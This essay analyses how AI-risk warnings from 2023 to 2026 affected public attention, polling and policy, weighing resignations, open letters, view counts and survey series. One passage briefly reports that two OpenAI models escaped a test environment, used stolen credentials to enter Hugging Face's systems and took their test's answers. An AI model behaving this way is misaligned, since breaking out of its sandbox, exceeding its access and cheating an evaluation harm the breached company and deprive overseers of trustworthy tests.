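# The measured effects of high-profile AI warnings on public opinion and policy

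## The warnings since 2023 and how their effects can be measured

Since 2023, people who build artificial intelligence have repeatedly warned the public that it could escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone. Some signed open letters. Others resigned from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable AI systems, and a few put shares at risk by resigning. A *costly warning* is a public warning whose speaker gives up something of value to make it, such as a job, shares or the freedom to work in the field. A company could also issue one by halting work on more powerful models while its competitors continue (a *lab-level pause*) and explaining why.

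A warning that changes policy usually does so in four steps. People notice it (attention). Some come to think AI is more dangerous (belief). The issue starts to affect how they vote or rank the country's problems (political priority), which is different from how worried they say they are. Legislators or officials then do something they would not otherwise have done (government action). Success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next, because millions of people can read a post and keep their opinions, and people who worry about AI can still vote based on prices. Politicians can also act without waiting for changes in public belief or priorities. For example, a senator who reads a resignation letter may act on it before polls show any change.

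### Seven warnings and what they cost

The first of these warnings was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories a week after the letter's date, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total eventually reached 31,810. People signed by filling in a web form, and signing did not commit anyone to stop alone, since the letter called for a pause that would "include all key actors". The letter also made concrete demands (new regulators,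 tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm, independent audits), so it is easier to compare with later laws than most of the warnings that followed are.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, announced on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google. He had long thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought so. His departure was milder than the protest resignation people often remember. Hinton was 75 and gave his age as part of the reason, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He also wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer, and he said that Google "has acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and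 voices fears about the field* (2023). WHDH described his post as part-time, so leaving it was a real but modest sacrifice near the end of his career.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the full text, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center, a non-profit, confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so the names are reliable. Signing did not commit anyone to a policy, and the three chief executives continued to develop AI.

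Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike left on 14 May. Together they had led the team working on how to control superhuman AI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and within weeks he joined Anthropic, where he continued in the same profession. Sutskever gave no reason, and Getahun noted that his position had been uncertain since he tried to remove Altman, so his exit counts as a warning mostly because of its association with the other departures. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left by August.

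The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage that Willison reproduces, reported that OpenAI's exit contracts barred departing employees for life from criticising the company. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Replying to a forum post by simeon_c, he said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, although he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

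He wrote that before OpenAI backed down. After Vox published the terms, Altman said the company had never used the clause. Within days, OpenAI told former staff in a memo that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Revokes Decision to Not Pay Former Employees* (2024). If OpenAI treated Kokotajlo like other former staff, he kept his units. The sacrifice was still genuine when he chose it, because he could not have known that the company would relent. But the claim that he "gave up" 85% of his wealth describes his choice and probably not the outcome.

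Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards team, resigned on 9 February 2026 and left to write poetry. His resignation letter warned that the world was in peril, but the warning was only partly about AI. NE Herald's *'World in peril’* (2026) reported that the letter named AI alongside "a whole series of interconnected crises". Commentators read an accusation about safety into it.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They feared that companies would soon use AI to automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated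 model development* (2026). akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day, when it had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI.

Signing the letter seems to have carried little risk for junior staff, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it too. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously, which suggests that some of them did see a risk. Zvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts that the signatories made up only about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and almost 10% at Anthropic alone.

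Jacob Coxon was on that list. Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, he resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person.) He also wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) adds that he had moved into safety research only a week before he quit. His accusation was mostly about where the race leads. He said in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors.

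Coxon gave up less than some headlines implied. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff there must stay six before any shares vest. He therefore gave up a salary and shares that would have started to vest two months later. He still holds equity in OpenAI, the other company he accused.

The money people give up to issue a warning is some evidence of their motives. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) notes that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. A chief executive who signs a letter about the power of AI could be promoting the company, but this is a less likely motive for someone who resigns before their shares vest. That person could still want fame or a reputation for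 integrity.

On what the speaker stood to lose, I would be hard to place anyone above Kokotajlo.

 

Kokotajlo probably had the most to lose by speaking out, followed by Coxon, then the people who left jobs without any known loss of shares, and finally the signatories of the three letters. Coxon gave two warnings within six weeks, but comparing them can't isolate the effect of what a speaker stands to lose, because his message also changed. In July he was one of 1,134 signatories asking for research into slowdown tools, and in September he was a lone insider accusing two companies of recklessness.

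### Why a change after a warning may have another cause

If worry about AI rises in the month after a resignation, the cause may be the resignation or something else that happened in the same period. Each of the seven warnings has at least one such *rival cause*.

| Warning | Rival causes in the same period |
| --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | OpenAI's release of GPT-4 |
| Hinton leaving Google, May 2023 | The pause letter; the spread of ChatGPT, then five months old |
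| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Hinton's interviews four weeks earlier |
| 2024 OpenAI departures | The aftermath of Altman's firing and return; Vox's report on exit contracts |
| Sharma leaving Anthropic, February 2026 | A turn in opinion against data centres |
| July 2026 letter | A break-in by OpenAI models at another company |
| Coxon resignation, September 2026 | The summer's break-ins; the data-centre backlash; the midterm campaign |

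The July break-in shows how hard it can be to separate a warning's effect on public opinion from the effect of the events behind it. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they took the answers to the test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) links the letter to the alarm that followed. If that is right, the break-in both pushed employees to sign and frightened the public, so opinion would have shifted around the time of the letter even if nobody outside the industry had read it.

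Opposition to data centres is another possible explanation for changes in public opinion about AI, though it developed more slowly. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites three separate trackers that date the turn against data centres to February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Some people who tell pollsters that AI should slow down may therefore be thinking about their electricity bills.

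Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an *availability cascade*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and a small accident of timing can start it. On this account, the reach of Coxon's posts is poor evidence that his argument was better than Sharma's or Hinton's.

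Measuring a warning's effect also requires knowing what people believed beforehand. The Center for AI Safety's release announcing the extinction statement cited a poll in which 61% of Americans already thought AI threatened humanity's future. A similar figure from July 2023 would not show whether the statement had any effect.

### Comparing two polls

The basic tool is the *repeated question*, a poll question that a pollster asks in the same words on several dates. Wording matters because "Are you concerned about AI?" and "Could AI end humanity?" draw different answers from the same person on the same day. Ideally the pollster also keeps the same question order and recruits respondents the same way.

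Even then, two samples differ by luck. If a share $p_1$ of $n_1$ people gives an answer in the first poll, and a share $p_2$ of $n_2$ people gives it in the second, the margin of error of the change, at the usual 95% level, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If two polls of 1,000 people each have answers near 40%, each fraction under the root is 0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000, or 0.00024. Their sum is 0.00048, its square root is about 0.0219, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.043. The two polls can therefore differ by about 4.3 points through sampling alone. Each poll alone has a margin of about 3 points, and readers often mistakenly judge the change against that smaller number.

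The real uncertainty is usually larger because pollsters weight their respondents to match the population. If weighting increases the variance by half, the 4.3-point threshold rises to about 5.3 points. A researcher who checks twenty questions should also expect about one of them to exceed the threshold even if opinion hasn't changed.

These margins matter because a warning's effect on the whole population is likely to be small. If a fifth of adults hear about a resignation and a tenth of those change their answer, the national figure moves by two points. A pollster would need about 4,600 people in each poll to detect that change, so two ordinary polls could show no change even if a warning had changed millions of people's minds.

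### Interviews just before and just after

Researchers can use a better design for sudden events. Many surveys take days or weeks to complete, and when news breaks partway through, researchers can compare people who answered just before the event with people who answered just after it. Political scientists call this the unexpected-event-during-survey design. Its main advantage is that it rules out slower causes. For example, a backlash against data centres that has built up for months affects Monday's respondents and Wednesday's equally.

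The comparison rests on two assumptions. The first is that the event's date is unrelated to who answers before or after it. This can fail because retired people may answer on the first day and busy parents on the tenth, so researchers check whether the people who answered before and after the event match on age, education and party. The second is that nothing else relevant happened at the same time. Researchers can probe this by repeating the comparison around a date when no news broke, or with a question that the event should not affect.

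Timing also limits the design. If 1,600 of 2,000 respondents answer before the event and only 400 after it, the formula gives a margin of about 5.4 points. The result also covers only the first few days, so it cannot show whether a change lasts.

This method would suit both Hinton's announcement and the Coxon resignation, because the public did not expect either. It is unclear whether anyone has applied it to an AI warning.

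### Following the documents

Polls are little help in showing whether a warning changed policy, because a government decides once and there is no sample to compare. The alternative is *process tracing*, which tests whether one event led to another by checking the documented steps between them. If a warning produced a law, the people who wrote the law must have known about the warning before they wrote it. The claim is false if they did not, but showing that they did is only weak evidence, since most politicians had heard of most of these warnings. Stronger evidence would be a draft that changed after the warning, or a government record in which an official gives the warning as the reason for the law.

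Dates alone can sometimes show whether a warning caused a policy. Huamani reported that Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns the day after the resignation and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. If his office already had a draft when Coxon resigned, the resignation did not cause the bill, though it may have changed when he announced it and how many people listened.

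OpenAI's retreat over vested shares in May 2024 is a small but unusually well-documented example. Kokotajlo refused to sign, Vox published the contract terms, Altman responded in public, and the memo to former staff went out within days. The order and speed of these events suggest that publicity triggered the change. But Altman said his team had already spent about a month fixing the paperwork, according to a commenter who quoted him under the post by simeon_c. A dated draft from before the Vox report would support him. If publicity did force the change, the news story about contracts mattered far more than anything Leike or Kokotajlo had said about the dangers of AI.

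## How much attention each warning received

View counts on X are the only measure of attention published for more than one of the seven warnings. They cover three, the posts in which Jan Leike, Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon explained why they had resigned. Lichtenberg gives the counts for Leike and Sharma. Forlini (2026) gives Coxon's count on the afternoon of 10 September, less than two days after he posted.

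| Speaker | Position on resigning | Views on X | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leike, May 2024 | Co-head of OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI | 6.1 million | Not stated |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Head of Anthropic's safeguards team | About 1 million | 48 hours |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Researcher, four months at Anthropic | Over 150 million | Under 48 hours |

Coxon had about 150 times as many views as Sharma over roughly the same length of time. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his count had reached 169 million by 13 September, which is 28 times Leike's figure.

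### What a view counts

X counts a view each time a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, even if the user doesn't follow the author or stop to read. Someone who sees the post on a phone and later on a laptop can count twice. Reposts put the post into the same feeds again, so a viral post probably has more repeat views per person than an ordinary one. If the average viewer saw Coxon's post three times (a made-up number, since X does not publish the real one), 169 million views would mean about 56 million people across every country where people use X.

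Some news reports treated the view count as a count of people or accounts, although neither number can be inferred from it. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg wrote of more than 100 million accounts.

The ratios are more reliable than the totals because repeat views inflate all three counts. X's audience and ranking system may have changed between Leike's post and Coxon's. But Sharma posted only seven months before Coxon, and the gap in views between their posts is larger than the gap between Leike's and Coxon's.

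A bigger problem is that view counts on X leave out people who heard about a warning elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton announced his departure from Google in the *New York Times*, and view counts don't include the people who read about it there. There is no published count for Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI either, and the pause letter and the extinction statement were web pages. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, notes that Coxon gave interviews the same day and that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Coxon very likely reached more people on X than Hinton did, but it is only a reasonable guess that he reached more people overall.

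### Press coverage and searches

Nobody appears to have published a count of news articles about each of the seven warnings, which would put them all on one scale. Academic studies of AI coverage are about broader questions.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The share containing words that evoke a risky situation or a warning rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, far more than chance would explain. Those words include "safe", so an article reassuring its readers could also count. References to unspecified "AI risks" became more common too. The warnings of spring 2023, including the pause letter, may have made coverage more alarmed, but the study can't separate their effect from that of millions of people trying ChatGPT, because it divides the articles at the chatbot's launch.

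Extinction was still a minor subject in news coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted this coverage by type of harm and found that existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, made up 6.7% in North America, compared with 50.9% for societal risks and 32.9% for legal and rights-related risks. The share for existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. These figures predate the 2026 warnings. They suggest that the three warnings of 2023 did not make extinction a leading theme of AI coverage, but they cannot show whether its share rose sharply for a few weeks and then fell.

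Article counts also depend on which outlets a researcher collects. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) lists the main outlets in a sample of 12,385 articles about AI's negative effects. Of the 7,983 American articles, about 39% came from seven business outlets, including Forbes (836 articles), Fortune (593) and Business Insider (523). The *New York Times* supplied 366 and CNN 161. A surge in articles in a sample like this would partly reflect what investors and managers were reading.

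Google Trends scores search interest from 0 to 100 instead of publishing the number of searches. A score of 100 marks the busiest moment in whatever period the user selects, so one enormous spike in 2026 could make a real peak in 2023 look negligible. Scores can also change for no apparent reason. Interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August, though none of the seven warnings came in those weeks. Public curiosity rarely ends overnight, so automated searches or a change in Google's data seem likelier causes. A researcher who expected a warning to have an effect that June could easily have attributed the jump to it.

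### How quickly attention faded

Only Coxon's warning has several published view counts, so it is the only one whose decline in attention can be tracked. He posted on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time. Axios reported over 115 million views on 9 September, Forlini over 150 million the next afternoon, and paddo 169 million on 13 September. About two-thirds of the views in those five days came within roughly the first day. Over the last three days the post gained about 6.5 million views a day, which was a small fraction of its opening rate but about as many as Leike's post received altogether.

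The press stayed interested for longer. On 5 October, nearly four weeks after the resignation, The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify that day at the request of the City Council's speaker, Julie Menin. But the hearing was news in its own right, and other developments, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei publicly calling for slower progress, had also given journalists new reasons to mention Coxon. How long a name stays in the news depends partly on how many other people act on the story, so it is weak evidence of how many readers still care.

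The evidence on how much attention the 2023 warnings received is only impressionistic. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (24 March 2026) describes a time when existential risk seemed to be all that anyone in AI wanted to discuss, after which people "moved on" to using AI for work, school and birthday parties. It appeared six weeks after Sharma's resignation, which suggests that his letter had not revived the subject for long. Lichtenberg, however, writes that the departures of Hinton and Sutskever remained reference points for years. Both accounts can be right, because journalists go on citing a famous warning as background long after their readers have stopped discussing it.

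### Did seniority or sacrifice predict reach?

Coxon, the most junior of the three people with view counts, had by far the largest audience. Coxon was 27 and had no reported role leading a team at either company, while Leike and Sharma had both led safety teams. Leike got about six times as many views as Sharma, but he left in the aftermath of Altman's firing and return, which many people were already following.

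Coxon's financial sacrifice cannot explain the early spread of his post either. The post already had more than 115 million views when he told Axios about his unvested shares on 9 September, so most of the people who spread it could have known only that he had quit his job. Kokotajlo, who risked far more money, did eventually reach a very large audience on Joe Rogan's podcast. That episode came out on the same day as Coxon's post, more than two years after Kokotajlo resigned, according to *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026).

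Three posts are too few to establish a rule, but they are enough to show that the warning from the most eminent or most self-sacrificing speaker does not always get the most attention. A sacrifice could still make people who have already seen a warning more likely to believe it.

### Why Coxon's post spread so far

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against data centres. They were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023, so there was no existing anger about them to draw attention to his warning. By September 2026, Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll had both found at least 71% of Americans opposed to a data centre in their area, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion. People already angry with AI companies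 may have been more willing to share an accusation against them.

The timing fits loosely. Sharma resigned just as opinion on data centres was turning, yet his letter got a sixth as many views as Leike's had received before there was any backlash. Opposition then grew over several months, but nothing in the polls grew 150-fold. Most of the complaints were about electricity bills and local disruption. Resentment over bills could make people more receptive to bad news about AI companies, but it wouldn't explain why they shared this piece of bad news rather than others.

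Others point to the summer's security incidents, above all the break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face. Forlini, quoted by Garfinkle, argues that the break-in gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that when Wired asked Coxon why his statement had drawn attention when similar ones had not, he called it "basically a question of timing" and mentioned the recent escapes. The newsletter Obsolete likewise credits the long run of AI news that began with the Hugging Face attack. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He argues that the break-in and OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, helped dry the ground by making people outside the industry feel that AI might concern them.

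The July 2026 letter helps test both explanations. It came out after the break-in and well after opinion had turned against data centres, yet Lichtenberg counts it among the warnings that drew a much weaker response, so public anxiety alone was not enough to draw a strong one. But the letter was also duller to share than Coxon's warning, because it made a cautious request on behalf of a group, while Coxon made a blunt accusation in his own name.

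Colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the reply within hours of the original post, before the post had received most of its views. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account.

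Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) judged that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation. A company can usually dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled or badly informed, but that defence fails when a senior current employee confirms the claim. The reply also gave people something new to argue about, because many saw it as a blunder or as a scheme to make Anthropic's technology look powerful before its shares went on sale.

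Insiders had agreed with warnings before. Three chief executives signed the extinction statement in 2023, but that was one sentence about global priorities. Hubinger put a number on his own fear and admitted that his employer lacked a plan. His part in the post's spread is still hard to measure, because popular posts attract replies, and some of his apparent influence may be due to how fast the post was already spreading.

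Coxon also gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, according to Lambert and Gizmodo. Lambert suspects, without offering proof, that Coxon told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to share the post, which Lambert describes as normal practice. These preparations would help explain why the post spread quickly at first, but they explain less of its eventual reach, since Hinton's departure also began with a major newspaper. Lambert thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far the post would spread.

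### How an availability cascade works

One would expect that unpredictability if luck played a large part. A small piece of luck could grow through what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade, which builds in a loop. It begins with the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

1. Someone makes a vivid claim, and it happens to get more exposure than similar claims.
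2. People who keep meeting the claim find it easier to recall, so it seems more plausible to them.
3. Some of them repeat it, which exposes more people to it.
4. Newcomers see how many others are taking the claim seriously and treat that as evidence. Some doubters keep quiet because disagreeing has become awkward.
5. Journalists and politicians respond to the visible concern, and their responses expose still more people to the claim.

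No one in the loop has to check whether the claim is true. The fourth step damages the crowd's judgement most, and economists have a simple model of it called an information cascade. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person's private judgement of it is right 60% of the time. People announce their verdicts one by one, having heard all the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. The first person announces their own judgement. The second does the same if their judgement matches the first verdict, and otherwise tosses a coin.

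If the first two verdicts agree, they outweigh the third person's private judgement, so the sensible thing for that person to do is to repeat them. Everyone afterwards is in the same position and does the same. If the first two disagree, they cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. A pair agrees on the right answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 × ½ = 0.48, and on the wrong answer with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 × ½ = 0.28. The chance that the crowd settles on the right answer is therefore

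$$\frac{0.48}{0.48+0.28}\approx 0.63$$

One person working alone is right 60% of the time, and a crowd of a million is right 63% of the time. The crowd is only slightly more accurate because everyone after the first few people is copying. In more than a third of cases, the whole crowd confidently repeats something false.

Real users of X have more information than the people in the model. They can read Coxon's reasons, look up what Hinton has said, or notice that the chief executives of the companies he accused have voiced similar fears. The model is most accurate for people who saw only that many others were talking about the post.

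The cascade complements the other explanations by accounting for the scale of the attention, which they do not explain on their own. Moderate differences in the public's mood, the bluntness of the message and what Hubinger wrote could each have made people a little more likely to share the post, and repeated sharing turns small differences into very large ones. Later warnings can help show how much was luck. If the public had become more willing to listen, comparable resignations after September 2026 should also have drawn tens of millions of views, but if Coxon was mainly lucky, most of them should have drawn far fewer, as Sharma's did.

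Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can make people seem to agree more than they do. Everyone can see who shared a warning, but people who read it and don't react only add to its view count.

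## Whether belief in AI danger rose after the warnings

Polls can show whether people believed a warning. Pollsters have questioned Americans about AI constantly since 2023, but they have seldom repeated a question in the same words. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys cover a single point in time and that comparable long-run data are rare.

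Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2022. But the largest increases came either while ChatGPT was spreading or in 2025 and early 2026, when there were few prominent warnings. In the few cases where a pollster asked the same question shortly before and after a warning, the answers barely changed.

### Concern that AI will end the human race

The polling company YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". This is the American survey question closest to the subject of the warnings. The table combines those who are very concerned and those who are somewhat concerned.

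| Interviews | Sample | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | — | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| September 2026 | — | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

YouGov's *the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race* (2023) provides the first reading, which came twelve days after the date on the pause letter. There is no earlier reading to compare with its 46%, so the figure cannot show how the letter affected public opinion.

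The April poll is a useful baseline because it came four weeks before Hinton left Google and eight weeks before the extinction statement. When YouGov asked again in November, concern was at 43%, three points lower. The formula in the first section gives a margin of error of 2.3 points for that change, or 2.8 if weighting increases the variance by half, so the fall is only just larger than chance would explain. Question order may explain part of it. According to YouGov, the extinction question came last of three in April, and earlier questions can affect how people answer later ones. It is safe to conclude only that concern was no higher in November than in April. Comparing the two polls would not reveal a rise in June that had faded by autumn.

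MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, which used YouGov's data, reported that the figure had fallen seven points to 36% by the end of 2024. The fall is well outside the margin of error (3.6 points, or 4.4 with the same allowance for weighting), so it was probably real. It happened in the same year that OpenAI's safety staff resigned.

Then concern rose again. YouGov (2025) put it at 37% in March 2025 and 43% at the end of June, a rise larger than the margin of error of about five points if March's sample was the usual size. The share of Americans expecting AI's effects on society to be negative also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Some other worries fell. In August 2024, 48% of employed Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry, but by June 2025 only 31% did.

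None of the seven warnings came between March and June 2025. The late-June interviews coincided with the unexplained jump in Google searches for "AI risk", so something other than a famous resignation or open letter may have caught the public's interest that month. If concern can rise six points in three months without a major warning, a six-point rise after a warning is not good evidence that the warning caused it.

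YouGov draws its respondents from people who volunteered to take surveys. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, leaves such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. Careless or joking respondents can inflate any extreme answer, and "very concerned about the end of the human race" is fairly extreme. If the share of such respondents stays about the same over time, the trend is still usable, though the levels are doubtful.

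The September 2026 row is harder to use than the others because its figures cover liberals and conservatives but not moderates, so they don't give a national total. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares these figures with 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. As a rough guide, if liberals are a quarter of adults, conservatives are a third, and everyone else answered as they had in 2023, national concern would be about four points above its 2023 level. That would put it at 47% or 50%, depending on which of the two 2023 polls is the baseline. Either would be the highest reading in the series, though perhaps only by a few points.

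It is also unclear whether YouGov interviewed these people before or after Coxon resigned on 8 September. Either way, the figures cannot isolate the effect of his resignation. If the interviews came first, it could not have influenced the answers. If they came afterwards, any change since the previous reading in the table, from June 2025, could also reflect the backlash against data centres and the break-in at Hugging Face.

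### The jump between 2022 and 2023

The sharpest rise in any repeated survey on extinction comes from Britain, where YouGov asks people to choose up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing "robots/artificial intelligence" was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% by mid-2023, according to YouGov (2023). No other cause gained between February 2022 and mid-2023.

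The pause letter, Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement, which YouGov's article mentions, may not explain the increase. ChatGPT also came out between the two readings, in November 2022. Talking to a machine that could write essays and computer code could by itself have made the idea of a dangerous AI easier to take seriously.

A poll from about February 2023, after people had tried ChatGPT but before the pause letter, would distinguish between the two explanations. If 15% had chosen AI by then, the warnings could have added only a couple of points, but if the figure had still been 7%, the warnings would look far more important. Either is possible, because the only polls are from February 2022 and mid-2023.

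YouGov may also have finished its interviews before the extinction statement appeared on 30 May 2023, since fifteen months after February 2022 is May 2023. In the same survey, AI rose in the list of possible causes of human extinction, but the share of Britons who thought such an event was likely in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%.

YouGov also asked Britons, before and after that summer, what came to mind first when they thought about AI. Early in 2023, probably just before the extinction statement, 17% mentioned its apocalyptic potential and 52% mentioned everyday effects such as those on jobs. In November, when the British government hosted a summit on AI safety and the newspapers were full of warnings, the figures were 18% and 50%, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*.

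Showing people a list of causes also prompts them to think of AI. When Rethink Priorities, a think tank that runs its own polls, asked Britons to name three likely causes of extinction without showing them a list, an estimated 9% named AI (*British Public Perception of Existential Risks*, 2024). The difference between the 17% and the 9% doesn't show that worry fell between 2023 and 2024, because remembering an answer is harder than picking one from a list.

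Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports a similar jump in its series of American surveys. Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
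| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew's is the most trustworthy of the long series because it recruits its panel at random. The wording has changed a little. In 2021 Pew referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do, but the answer options were the same. Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has stayed at that level. ChatGPT is again the obvious alternative to the warnings as a cause, and it reached people who never read an open letter.

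Belief in AI danger has been flat since 2023, with every survey result within two points of the others. Two polls the size of the latest, which surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026, could differ by up to 2.3 points by chance alone.

Pew's question could also miss a large increase in how strongly people feel, because someone who was mildly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now terrified would give the same answer both times. It would not detect a shift from worrying about lost jobs to worrying about extinction either.

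### Spring 2023, before and after

Rethink Priorities (2023) polled Americans twice after ChatGPT's release, so comparing the two polls avoids the problem of the release falling between them. It asked in mid-April, and again on 2 and 3 June, how much people worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement both came between the two polls.

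Between April and June, the share answering "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, and the share answering "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. In June, 68% still worried "only a little bit" at most. Rethink Priorities measured the change with the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person from June is more worried than a randomly chosen person from April, with ties counting as half. It would be 50% if nothing had changed. The estimate was 52%, and its uncertainty range included 50%.

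This is decent evidence that the two warnings did not alarm the public within days. It is weaker evidence about whether they changed belief in extinction risk, since a person can think AI might destroy humanity by 2100 without worrying about it day to day. The June interviews also began only three days after the extinction statement, so the result excludes any effect on people who heard about it later.

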